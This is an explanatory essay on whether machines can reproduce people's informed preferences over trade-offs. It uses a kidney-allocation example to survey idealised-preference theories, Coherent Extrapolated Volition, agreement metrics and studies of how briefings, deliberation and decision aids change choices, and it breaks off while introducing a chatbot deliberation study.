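# Whether machine decision procedures can reproduce informed human preferences over trade-offs

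## What it means for a machine to reproduce an informed preference

A trade-off is a choice in which getting more of one valued thing means getting less of another, as when a cheaper flat has a longer commute or a stronger drug has worse side effects. Economists have long tried to measure the rates at which people make these exchanges, and philosophers have argued over how much weight a preference deserves when its holder is poorly informed. Computer scientists took up the subject later, because machines now make or advise on such choices, from ranking patients for treatment to buying things for customers. All three fields bear on whether a machine can make the choices that people would make if they were well informed.

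A person's instructions to a machine may not fully convey what they want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared AI agents given a person's past choices with agents given the same person's written instructions. The past choices were the better guide overall, though not for everyone. This was mostly because people struggled to put their preferences into words.

### Preferences, trade-off rates and one kidney

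The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) defines a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, in which an agent prefers X to Y. "Subjective" here means only that the evaluation belongs to somebody. A preference can be partial, covering a single aspect such as cost, or total, covering everything the person thinks relevant. Hausman (2024), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, argues that preferences in economics are and should be total. He also rejects revealed preference theory, which defines preferences by choices, and he defends both positions against Erik Angner, Francesco Guala and Johanna Thoma. If preferences are only patterns of choice, a machine can reproduce them by copying the choices. But if they are evaluations that guide choice together with beliefs, a person with a false belief can choose the option they would rank lower, and a machine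 that copies the choice will copy the mistake.

The discussion uses one small example throughout. One kidney is available for transplant. Patient A would gain 12 years of life and has no dependants. Patient B would gain 8 years and has two dependants. The patients are otherwise alike.

Somebody who cares about both life years and dependants needs a trade-off rate, which is how much of one thing a person would give up for one unit of another. Let a dependant count for *r* life years. Then:

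- Patient A scores 12.
- Patient B scores 8 + 2*r*.

The scoring rule ranks B higher when *r* is above 2, A higher when *r* is below 2, and the two patients equally when *r* is exactly 2. The rule is a utility function, which gives higher numbers to preferred options. Such a function exists only if the preferences meet certain consistency conditions. The rule is also a decision procedure, a fixed method that takes a description of the options and returns a choice. A language model that reads a paragraph about the two patients and names one of them is a decision procedure too, although nobody can locate its value of *r*.

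Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) put questions very like this one to real people in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. They showed participants pairs of fictional patients and asked who should receive the only kidney. They treat the choice as a moral one because the patient not chosen keeps waiting and may die. One pair set 10 years of life and one elderly dependant against 20 years and no dependants, and 52.9% of answers favoured the patient with the dependant. The two patients also differed in waiting time, working hours and weight, so the near-even split does not yield a value for *r*.

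### Three targets

Suppose Ruth reads the two descriptions and picks B within seconds, picturing B's two dependants as small children. Her rate is 3, which gives B 14 points to A's 12. She then learns that the dependants are adult relatives who have other people to look after them. She thinks it over and her rate drops to 1, which lowers B's score to 10, so she would now give the kidney to A.

A machine could be built to reproduce any of three preferences. The first is Ruth's immediate choice, which was B. The second is her informed preference, which is what she prefers after actually receiving and considering the relevant information. That is A. The third is her idealised preference, which is what she would prefer with full information and no errors of reasoning. Nobody has full information and perfect reasoning, and philosophers disagree about whether idealised preference is the right standard.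 Ruth's idealised preference might be A, or it might be B because of facts that no hospital could collect.

The terms used in the literature do not match these targets exactly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) lists "informed preferences" among the things an AI system might follow, and explains them as what a person would want if they were rational and informed. Because that condition is hypothetical, these are idealised preferences in the sense used here. He points out that anyone pursuing this approach must apply a corrective filter to the preferences they observe, and so no longer relies strictly on observation. He adds that a rational, informed person could still want to harm themselves or others.

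He argues that immediate choices are not enough to go on, because people sometimes choose out of ignorance or addiction, and people who have had little learn not to ask for more. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that preferences inferred from behaviour are insufficient, for much the same reasons.

There is some direct evidence that people do not always keep their first answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 members of the American public about kidney allocation. Four of them changed an opinion during the conversation. Six were unsure of their judgments, and some noted that more information about the patients might change their decision. Twenty interviews are too few to show how common this is, and the researchers did not set out to measure the effect of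 a briefing. Still, the interviews give reason not to assume that a person's immediate choice matches their informed preference.

Researchers can directly check only two of these targets. They can record what Ruth picks at once and what she picks after a briefing. No experiment records her idealised preference, so no accuracy figure measures agreement with it. Much of the available data concerns immediate choices. In the second of Boerstler and colleagues' two studies, the median response time for each repeated kidney question was between five and seven seconds.

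### Three senses of "reproduce"

"Reproduce" is equally ambiguous. It can mean representation, where the preferences can be written in a form a machine can use; prediction, where the machine correctly names choices it has not seen; or acceptance, where the informed person would accept the machine's decisions. Success in one sense does not guarantee success in the next, as Ruth's case shows.

Ruth's preferences fit the formula "life years plus *r* times dependants", so representation succeeds. But a machine given only her choice of B over A can infer only that *r* is above 2. Suppose the next choice is between patient C, who would gain 15 years and has no dependants, and patient D, who would gain 10 years and has one. D scores higher only if *r* exceeds 5. At her initial rate of 3, Ruth scores C at 15 and D at 13 and picks C. A machine with the right formula but an estimate of 6 for *r* would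 wrongly predict D. Gabriel cites a general version of this problem from work on inferring goals from behaviour, which is that any observed behaviour is optimal under a large set of reward functions (numerical statements of a goal).

More answers would narrow the range. Suppose the machine arrives at 3 and then correctly predicts every choice Ruth makes before anyone briefs her. It gives the kidney to B, but after the briefing she would reject that decision and want the kidney to go to A.

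Training the machine on choices Ruth makes after a briefing would fix that failure, but a machine that predicts her choices poorly can still make decisions she accepts, at least where the options are equally good. If her informed rate is exactly 2, the patients tie and she might as well toss a coin. A machine that guesses the result of her toss will be wrong half the time, yet she has no complaint about either decision.

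The opposite case, in which a machine picks the right patient for reasons the person does not share, is more worrying. Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, fitted several kinds of model to the kidney-allocation choices of one participant, P4. Their own model predicted 78% of the choices they had kept back for testing. According to this model, P4 cared a good deal about whether a patient had any dependants, cared much less about whether there were one or two, and considered life years only when a patient had none. A standard weighted-sum model predicted 76% and showed neither pattern. Accuracy varied by about four or five points either way over repeated tests, so the difference between the two models is too small to show which account of P4 is right.

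The difference can change who receives the kidney. In the running example, with a weight of 3, B scores 14 and wins if the weight applies to each dependant, but scores 11 and loses to A if it applies once, for having any dependants. Two machines that differ in this way could agree on nearly every pair in a test and still disagree on this one.

Some people care about this directly. Cousins and colleagues quote a participant in the earlier interviews who worried that AI systems "don't think like a human". Of the 20 people interviewed, 13 thought AI might be useful in kidney allocation, and 17 wanted cautious use with substantial human oversight. Others may not want an AI to match their own actions if they think it could do better, as *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) observes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that people construct preferences from their values,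 norms and reasons, which makes preferences useful proxies for values but the wrong thing to aim at. Even without this stronger claim, predictive accuracy is at most evidence of acceptance. To find out whether Ruth accepts a decision, somebody has to show it to her, and probably the reasons for it.

### Scoring a machine against a person

Prediction is the easiest of these senses to measure, and most published figures concern it. The usual measure is held-out accuracy, the share of a person's choices excluded from training that a model predicts correctly. Cousins and colleagues fitted a separate model to each participant using 70% of that person's answers, tested it on the other 30%, and repeated this 20 times. Ordinary weighted-sum models averaged 90% accuracy on a set of kidney data with 15 participants and 89% on another with 40.

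That is close to the best anyone could hope for. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) found that people changed their answers to repeated kidney questions 6–20% of the time on average, which keeps any predictor's accuracy below 100%. But a very simple method can also score high. Boerstler and colleagues chose three of the repeated questions in their second study because nearly everyone would agree on them, and more than 99% of answers to each went the same way. On three controversial questions, the majority shares were 63.2%, 52.9% and 71.9%. A machine that stored only the six majority answers would match about 81% of responses without having a value for *r* or any representation of what a life year is.

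One correction is to ask how much agreement would arise by chance. The standard statistic, Cohen's kappa, is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement to expect if the two sets of answers kept their overall proportions but had no connection with each other. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance-level agreement gives 0. Suppose Ruth judges 100 pairs, each with one patient who would gain more years and one who has more dependants. She picks the longer-gaining patient 80 times. The table scores three imaginary machines against her.

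| Machine | Observed agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the longer-gaining patient | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Names that patient 80 times, matches Ruth on 80 pairs | 80% | 68% | 0.38 |
| Names that patient 80 times, matches Ruth on 90 pairs | 90% | 68% | 0.69 |

The top two machines have identical accuracy but different kappa scores, because one of them always gives the same answer and so misses every case in which dependants changed Ruth's mind.

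The list of six majority answers would still score well on kappa, however. If the patients swap sides of the screen at random, "left" and "right" each come up about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and the list's 81% accuracy becomes a kappa of about 0.62. The list gets the easy questions right, and kappa counts this as agreement beyond chance. Detecting the problem requires a comparison with simple baselines. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) argues that accuracy on individuals means little without one. Its main baseline was a table of the most common answers among people with the same demographic traits, which matched 58.9% of individual answers to questions about American social attitudes. Four language models given the same traits did no better, though none was among the strongest of late 2026.

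Kappa can also rise when predictions get no closer to people's actual answers. In *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations*, Huang and Lee (2026) had three language models predict how 340 Americans answered two questions about vaccines, and scored the predictions with a version of kappa that penalises large misses more heavily. The scores ran from 0.14 to 0.43. On a question with three possible answers, one model put 86% of people in the middle category, although 43% had given the most confident answer. Rewording the prompts raised kappa in 23 of 24 comparisons. In eight of those 23, the average squared error also rose, so the gain in kappa came from the predictions being more spread out.

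For trade-offs, a more telling check is to change one feature and see whether the machine's choice switches when the person's does. At her initial rate of 3, Ruth gives B the kidney when B would gain 8 years. If that gain is cut to 5 years, B's score drops to 11 and she chooses A. A machine that has learned her rate also switches to A, at a gain of about 6 years. The machine that always picks the longer-gaining patient chooses A in both cases, and the list of majority answers has no entry for the altered pair.

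## Full information as the standard, and the objections to it

Nobody can record Ruth's idealised preference, but anyone who wants a machine to aim at it has to define it. Philosophers have worked on the definition for more than a century, mostly while trying to say what is good for a person. They started from the problem that people want things that turn out badly for them and fail to want things they would enjoy. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of someone who has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste. He credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the usual remedy, which is to ask what a person thoroughly acquainted with both options would prefer. Later accounts require full information but differ over what that involves.

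### Four ways to idealise

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's existing desires against facts and logic. The person repeatedly brings the relevant available information to mind, as vividly as possible and at a suitable moment. Brandt called this cognitive psychotherapy. Desires that survive it are rational and those that fade are irrational, whatever they are desires for. Ruth would picture the two adult relatives and the people who look after them each time she leaned towards patient B. If her leaning faded, it would be irrational by Brandt's test. Because the test uses only available information, its result depends on the science of the day. Don Loeb objected that this makes a person's good implausibly relative, according to gwern's *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of this literature on the web forum LessWrong.

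Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, distinguishes the person who needs advice, A, from the person who has the information to give it, A+. A+ is A with unlimited powers of thought and imagination, faultless reasoning about means and ends, and complete knowledge of A's own body, mind, history and surroundings. What is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to step into A's place. What A+ wants for A+ does not count, because it may be useless to A. For example, A+ already has all the information and so has no use for more, but may well want A to look for some.

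Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows that Lonnie is dehydrated, that milk would make this worse, and that Lonnie will find clear liquids distasteful. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want the clear liquids. They are good for Lonnie because of the facts about his body, tastes and circumstances, and Lonnie-Plus's wish only reflects those facts. Railton adds that a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, together with the facts about a person, would show what is good for that person without the need to imagine a fully informed counterpart. A machine with such a theory could compute what is good for Lonnie, but Railton did not have the theory to offer.

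David Lewis's *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, defines a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. Lewis then has to specify what valuing is, what sort of thing can be a value, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He takes valuing something to be desiring to desire it. His ideal conditions, as Sobel notes, require perfectly accurate imagination but not knowledge of every truth. Ruth might lean towards B and yet, on imagining both outcomes accurately, wish that she leaned towards A. On Lewis's account, that wish determines what she values. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, points out that theories of this kind have a recurring problem with what to say if people's responses fail to converge.

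Ideal observer theory replaces the particular person with an imaginary observer. In Roderick Firth's 1952 version, moral judgments are about what this observer would approve of. The observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them, has no personal stake and no passions, is consistent, and is otherwise normal. Firth excluded moral knowledge because it would make the definition circular. If all such observers agree, there is one verdict on who should get the kidney, and it is the same for Ruth as for everyone else.

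That makes the ideal observer a poor target for a machine meant to reproduce Ruth's preferences. Suppose her trade-off rate differs from her neighbour's because they care about different things. If impartiality and calm would remove the difference, the verdict is no longer particularly hers. If they would not, ideal observers can differ in the same way, and there is no single verdict. Railton's account keeps what is particular to Ruth, but it concerns a person's own good. Ruth gains nothing from either transplant, so applying the account to her means asking what Ruth-Plus would want her to choose for other people. Sobel thinks that his own defence of idealisation, at least, extends from a person's good to their reasons for acting.

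### Why idealise at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why full-information accounts give informed preferences more weight than uninformed ones. People charge a watch's battery because a charged watch tracks the time better, and the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading determined the time, any reading would be correct and there would be no reason to charge the battery. Enoch argued that the same holds for preferences. If a person's preferences settle what she has reason to do, her uninformed ones should serve as well as any. Improving them makes sense only if there is already a right answer that they could miss, but then that answer determines what she has reason to do, and her preferences are only a way of finding it.

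Sobel replies with a test of which ice cream somebody likes best. A careful tester cleanses the palate between flavours and varies the order of tasting. These steps give the taster an accurate impression of each flavour without presupposing a correct favourite, and the taster's liking then determines the favourite. Sobel holds that a desire based on a false impression is in a sense not a desire for the actual option. Ruth's first choice fits this description well, because she wanted the kidney to go to a patient with two small children and there was no such patient.

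Enoch conceded in his original paper that his argument does not apply to philosophers who openly propose revising the ordinary concept of value, as Brandt and Railton did. He stood by the rest in a rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's reply seems strong enough for cases like Ruth's, but it justifies a standard short of full information. It gives a reason to correct her picture of the dependants, but not to teach her the boiling point of lead. Sobel himself says that a person can get an accurate sense of an option without knowing every truth. A machine builder who accepts his reasoning has grounds for aiming at informed preferences, but weaker grounds for aiming at the preferences of a fully informed self.

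### Whether one mind could have the information

If the aim is an accurate impression, somebody has to decide which impressions are accurate. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of Good*, objects that the same facts can move a person differently depending on how the person represents them. Ruth could read that patient A would gain four more years than patient B, or that A would gain 50% more years. She could read the word "dependants" in a table or watch a film of the two relatives at home. Brandt's instruction to make the facts vivid does not determine which representation to use. Sobel's standard helps a little, because it rules out any representation that gives a false impression, such as a photograph of small children. But it does not decide between the table and the film if both are accurate. Ruth could be shown both, but the order might then affect her preference.

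Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), raised a problem about lives. Some knowledge seems to come only from living through a thing, and living through one thing can rule out living through another as it would have been. His example is the first kiss. An adviser who has been through thousands of possible ones can no longer experience any of them as a person who has never kissed anybody. gwern's summary sorts the adviser's options:

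- An adviser who does not live a life misses whatever only experience reveals.
- An adviser who lives the lives one after another carries memories into each that its real occupant would not have.
- An adviser who forgets each life before starting the next can produce verdicts that disagree, and it is unclear how to combine them.

Most of the replies lower the standard. gwern would drop the assumption that the adviser must never err. The same summary reports that Stephen Campbell proposed comparing lives two at a time, with a points system to break ties, and accepted a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denied that the adviser has to take up the viewpoint of a life in order to assess it. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* goes further and rejects the idea that a person's preferences over two lives determine which is better for them. On that view, a life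 should be judged by how people feel about it while they are leading it, not by how they would have felt about it had they led a different one. Much of this does not apply to the kidney choice, since Ruth is not choosing between two lives of her own, but it does apply to someone deciding whether to have children and to a machine that decides for them.

### Whether the informed self can speak for the actual one

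Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that the fully informed adviser may become someone whose wishes carry no weight with the person being advised. Norlin (1995) illustrates this with a person who freely points out her friends' faults. Her adviser must be able to feel for the friends to understand how this affects them. If the person herself cannot feel for them, the adviser's wish that she would stop may not move her, and she could say that the adviser is not really her.

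Railton designed his account partly to meet this objection, since A+, the fully informed adviser, has to advise A as A is. Beaulieu (1997) adds that a person's motivations include ideals about what kind of person to be, so the tactless friend may care about the adviser's view after all if she would like to be kinder. Sobel points out that travellers ask locals where to eat and do not find the resulting desires alien. The comparison works for restaurants, where the local and the traveller mostly want the same thing, but it is less convincing for a change of character. For Norlin, whether ordinary people would care what their adviser wanted is an empirical question. He also notes that Rosati's arguments apply only where "full" means everything there is to know, and suggests that she might accept an account limited to what the person is capable of knowing.

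Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, finds that Railton gives no rule for how A+, the fully informed version of a person A, should turn wishes that suit A+ into wishes that suit A. Telling A+ to be benevolent would be circular, because benevolence means promoting A's good, which is what the account was supposed to define. Shemmer imagines an A+ who undergoes a religious conversion that the evidence permits but does not require. A+ now wants A to convert too, though converting would be unreasonable from A's standpoint. Shemmer proposes that advice should count only if A could in principle reasonably accept it, either directly or because someone A has good reason to trust could see the justification. He argues that the resulting account is coherent but no longer matches what people ordinarily mean by well-being. His condition would still be a sensible one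 to put on a machine.

### The same facts in two orders

Even if all of these problems had solutions, there would still be the question of the route by which a person becomes informed. Before any briefing, Ruth counts each dependant as equal to 3 life years. Suppose she is then told two true things about patient B.

- Both dependants are adults who have other people to look after them. Ruth discounts whatever concern she has for them at that point, and her rate falls to a third of what it was.
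- Both dependants lost a close relative last year. This moves Ruth, and her rate rises by 1.5, wherever it started.

Patient A scores 12 throughout, and B scores 8 plus twice the rate.

| Order | Rate after the first fact | Rate after the second | B's score | Ruth's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carers, then bereavement | 1 | 2.5 | 13 | B |
| Bereavement, then carers | 4.5 | 1.5 | 11 | A |

Ruth ends up with the same facts either way, believes nothing false and makes no reasoning errors. The results differ because in the second order she discounts the new sympathy along with the old. From a starting rate *r*, the first order leads to *r*/3 + 1.5 and the second to (*r* + 1.5)/3, which is *r*/3 + 0.5. They always differ by one life year per dependant. The two orders produce opposite choices for any starting rate between 1.5 and 4.5.

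The repeated exposure Brandt asked for does not remove the effect of order here. If Ruth hears the two facts alternately for long enough and reacts the same way each time, her rate settles at 2.25 just after she hears about the bereavement and 0.75 just after she hears about the carers, so she switches patients every time. Real people probably react less to a fact they have heard before. The switching would then stop, but their final choice could still depend on which fact they heard first.

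Railton saw the difficulty. He hoped to reach A+ through a chain of small changes in belief, but conceded in a footnote that it is "a big 'if'" whether the order of change is insignificant in the end. He also suggested that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying everything A+ believes might determine what A+ wants. Ruth is a counterexample to that hope, if anybody is like her. A defender could answer that a perfectly rational Ruth would notice the effect of the order and correct for it. But she reached both 1.5 and 2.5 by honest reflection, and nothing in the facts or in logic determines which she should correct towards.

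If the order in which someone learns the facts can change what they prefer, they may have no single informed preference, even about one kidney. One could count only the preferences that stay the same in every order and leave the rest unranked, but this would be hard to check because even ten facts have 3,628,800 possible orders.

### Handing the idealisation to a machine

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a goal for an AI far more capable than humans. The AI would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together, and it would act where those predicted wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the conditions as knowing everything the AI knew, being able to consider all the arguments, and having perfect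 self-knowledge and better self-control.

Yudkowsky's proposal idealises people more boldly than Railton's does. It changes their characters as well as their knowledge, and has them develop in one another's company, so Rosati's worry about advisers who have become strangers applies with more force. Yudkowsky partly answers this worry by saying that the machine should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would wish. Ruth could then have a say in how a machine should treat her two orders, although her answer might also depend on what she had heard first.

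The machine is supposed to do less where people's extrapolated wishes diverge. In Arbital's example, nearly everybody might object to an AI turning them into paperclips but agree on little else, and the machine would then act on that objection. The original paper calls unpredictability in what a person would come to want "spread", and makes it easier for extrapolated wishes to block an action than to demand one. The same restraint applies within a single person. Yudkowsky remarks on the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page that the word "coherent" doesn't guarantee that anybody's extrapolated wishes are consistent, and that the machine should act on the parts that are. If reflection could settle on any of several conclusions, the machine should keep acceptable courses open and "not try to decide itself".

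That is a reassuringly cautious rule for reshaping the world, but it doesn't help with allocating the kidney. Ruth's reflection can settle on A or on B, and if both options are left open, the organ will become unusable and neither patient will get it.

Yudkowsky considered his 2004 proposal obsolete almost as soon as he published it, according to LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thought he had confused a starting procedure for an AI with a description of a good place to live. The wiki lists the main problems as the enormous difficulty of writing such a program and the possibility that human values do not converge. Arbital still presents the idea as a target for people who are extremely confident that they can align an AI on something so complicated.

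### What remains to test against

No experiment can record a fully informed choice, so the best available test of a machine is whether it predicts the better informed choice that Ruth makes after a briefing. The experimenter has to decide which facts to include and how to present and order them, and each decision can change the result. If her choice stops changing as the briefings get longer, that is some evidence that it would survive further facts, but a fact like the one about the carers could still change it.

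Railton warned that informing somebody can disturb their psychology in ways that alter the very thing one wants to observe. Even asking people to reflect on their preferences tends to affect what they report. A comparison group that spends the same time on an irrelevant briefing would separate the effect of the facts from the effect of sitting through a briefing and answering questions. The effect of the order in which people learn the facts is harder to isolate, because a person cannot unlearn the first fact, so no experiment can cleanly test both orders on the same person. Randomising the order across many people shows how far it shifts a group's choices, but not which individuals would have chosen differently.

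The effect of order also limits how accurately a machine can predict participants' choices. Suppose that order decides the choice of one participant in five, that each participant hears the facts in one of two orders at random, and that the machine is not told which. It would on average get only half of those participants right, so even if it predicted everyone else perfectly, its accuracy would average 90%. Telling the machine the order would remove that limit, but it would then be predicting what a participant prefers after one particular briefing.

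## What happens to preferences when people are informed

Researchers have informed people in several ways, from hours of organised discussion to a single number on a screen. Some methods supply facts, some supply arguments, and one only shows people what they have already chosen. Researchers usually measure the effect by asking the same questions before and after, or by comparing people who received the information with people who did not.

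### Deliberative polls

A deliberative poll surveys a random sample of people before and after balanced briefing and discussion. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method at Stanford in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had the time and resources to consider it. A typical poll has five steps:

1. The organisers recruit a random sample and ask for opinions on a list of policy proposals, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
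2. Participants receive briefing materials with arguments for and against each proposal.
3. They discuss the proposals in small groups with a moderator.
4. Each group agrees on questions, which experts with competing views answer in front of everyone.
5. Participants take the original survey again.

Many of these polls also have a control group, which answers both surveys and does nothing in between.

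America in One Room is a series of deliberative polls in the United States. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) describes the 2021 poll on climate and energy, in which 962 people deliberated online in 104 small groups and another 661 served as controls. Software ran the discussions, limiting each turn to 45 seconds and nudging people who had not spoken. Participants' opinions changed significantly on 66 of the 72 propositions. In a sample of nearly a thousand, even a small shift can be statistically significant, so this count does not measure how far opinions moved.

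*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) gives a better idea of how much opinions change, using 65 proposals from four deliberative polls, three of which were in the America in One Room series. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points on the ten-point scale, and the standard deviation of opinion, which measures how spread out the answers are, fell by 0.13. These changes are modest, at least when averaged over many proposals.

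Some of the narrowing may have nothing to do with deliberation. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two international polls run with the technology company Meta, with 6,342 and 1,529 respondents. Views within the control groups consistently converged between each poll's two surveys, though these groups had received no briefing. The people who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others.

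The same researchers used a language model to code 6,232 statements from 116 discussion groups in a third poll. Opinion in a group tended to move towards the position its members had voiced more support for, and more strongly where they had justified it well. The novelty of an argument to the group made no comparable difference. Even people who had not spoken on a topic tended to move with their group, although the link was weaker. The data are observational, so they do not establish that the discussion caused the movement. But if it did, a participant's considered opinion depends partly on which group the organisers happened to put them in, much as Ruth's choice of patient depended on the order she heard two facts in.

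### Patient decision aids

A patient decision aid is a leaflet, video or website that describes the available treatments, gives their chances of benefit and harm, and often helps patients work out what matters most to them. The choices it covers are closer to the trade-offs in the kidney example than those in a policy poll, because a patient may have to give up some safety or comfort for a better chance of recovery.

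In 2024, Dawn Stacey and colleagues reviewed 209 randomised trials of patient decision aids, with 107,698 participants, for the medical research network Cochrane. People who used an aid scored about 12 points higher out of 100 on knowledge tests than people who received usual care. They were also about 75% more likely to make an informed choice that matched their values, in the 21 trials that measured this.

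The effect on which treatment people chose is less clear. In the 2017 edition of the review, people who used an aid were about 14% less likely to choose major elective surgery, but the result was of borderline statistical significance. Better knowledge need not change a choice, since a patient who wants surgery may still want it after learning the risks. A machine that copied this patient's first choice would match the informed preference, and a study that counted only changes of mind would miss the benefit of the aid.

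Measuring how well treatment matches a patient's stated values avoids this problem, but researchers then need a decision procedure of their own to judge which treatment those values favour.

### Showing people that their choices conflict

People can also learn about their own choices. Suppose someone draws one of 100 lottery tickets and has to make two separate choices between a safe option and a risky one.

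| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice one, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Choice one, risky | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Choice two, safe | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Choice two, risky | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Within each choice, tickets 12–100 pay the same whichever option the person takes. The sure-thing principle holds that such tickets should not affect the decision. The two choices are identical on the remaining tickets, so anyone who takes the safer option in one should take it in the other. Yet many people take the guaranteed million in choice one and the risky option in choice two. The economist Maurice Allais, who devised problems of this kind, thought the pattern reasonable. In 1952 he posed such problems to Leonard Savage, the statistician whose theory included the principle. Savage violated his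 own principle, decided on reflection that he had made a mistake, and changed his answer.

In 1974 the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky tested whether other people would do the same. They gave 29 people arguments about the principle and then let them choose again. Breaking it remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the money was imaginary, but a later experiment with 147 volunteers and real payments had a similar result. The 60 people who had broken the principle read an argument for keeping it, and 32 of them then kept it. The other 87 read Allais's argument for breaking it, and 33 of them then broke it. The share who broke the principle was about 41% both before and after. Each argument changed many minds, so people's final preferences depended a good deal on which argument they had read.

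Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, let people judge their own choices by principles they had already accepted. They first asked 110 participants, mostly undergraduates, whether they wanted each of six principles of consistent choice to make decisions for them. About 85% said yes to any given principle. The participants then chose between lotteries that previous studies had found likely to lead people to violate these principles. Finally, they saw each conflict between their choices and a principle they had selected. They could change the choices, drop the principle, do both, or change nothing, and any of these decisions could affect their pay.

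The table gives the results for all six principles together and for four of them separately. The percentages are shares of violations, not of people, and the small remainder in each row covers other changes.

| Principle | Violations | Changed the choice | Dropped the principle | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Removing an option you didn't pick should not change your pick | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
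| If you pick A over B and B over C, pick A over C | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Parts that two options share should not matter | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Pick the option with the better chance of reaching any given prize | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |

Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many violations of choice principles are mistakes by the chooser's own standards. To check whether people were merely obeying rules, they also offered the reverse of each principle, such as picking C over A after picking A over B and B over C. Only about 10% selected these reversed principles. When those people then violated a reversed principle they had selected, they changed their choices in 20% of cases and dropped the principle in 35%.

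However, the overall figure of 47% combines very different results. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data one principle at a time and allowed for some participants contributing many violations. People were significantly more willing to change their choices for the sensible version than for its reverse with only two of the six principles (the second and third rows of the table). A new online experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the principle about removing an option, though the effect was smaller.

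The conflicts that people left in place have at least two possible explanations. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may not see why their choices violate the more complicated principles, even when somebody points it out. Or people may understand and disagree, as Allais did. Nielsen and Rehbeck's online follow-up, which tested the principle about shared parts, gives some support to the second explanation. Participants who scored below average on a test of reflective reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the principle (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either (27% against 30%). If careful thought simply led people to change their choices, we would expect the higher scorers to favor that option more strongly than the lower scorers did.

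The two principles that held up are the more useful ones for trade-offs. Under one of them, someone who would give a kidney to B when A, B and C are waiting should still give it to B if C drops out. When a person breaks this principle and then corrects the choice, a machine would do better to learn from the corrected choice.

### Adding a prediction

The kidney example has so far treated the years a patient would gain as a known fact, but in a hospital they would be a forecast. Narayanan, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *How Does Predictive Information Affect Human Ethical Preferences?*, tested whether forecasts change how people weigh other factors. They showed online workers pairs of patients who needed the same kidney and asked which patient should get it. One group saw three verifiable facts about each patient: how long the patient had waited, how advanced the disease was, and whether the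 patient had once donated a kidney. The other group also saw each patient's predicted chance of surviving five years after the transplant, which ranged from 72% to 98%.

People's preferences changed even when the prediction was the same for both patients. The researchers had expected it to make no difference in these cases, since it favours neither patient. The change may be sensible. A worker who sees only that one patient is sicker may assume that this patient is less likely to survive the operation, and learning that both have the same chance removes that assumption. The researchers similarly suggest that people consider what a prediction already takes into account and adjust the weight they give to the other facts.

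A second experiment varied the source of the prediction. Workers relied more on a prediction when they believed it came from an AI rather than a doctor, and the AI prediction also led them to give less weight to the verifiable facts. In an exploratory breakdown, most of the difference came from workers under 40. Relying more on the AI prediction would be justified only if AI predictions were more accurate, and the workers had no evidence of that in the choice itself.

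In *Just Resource Allocation?* (2022), people decided which of two households should receive limited help. After seeing numerical predictions of outcomes, they switched from favouring the more vulnerable household to favouring the better outcome about a third of the time. When the household descriptions also included risk predictions, people who already favoured vulnerable households chose them more often, and people who favoured good outcomes chose them less often. An average over everyone would partly hide these opposite shifts.

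### Talking to a language model

A conversation with a chatbot is much cheaper than a deliberative poll, and DeliberationBench tests whether it changes opinions in similar ways. Hewitt and colleagues recruited 4,088 Americans online and assigned each to one of 12 topics, which together covered the 65 proposals from the earlier polls. The topics included taxes, benefits, voting, energy and the design of chatbots. Participants rated the proposals on their topic before and after talking to one of six language models. The models, all released in 2025, were OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek's V3.1.

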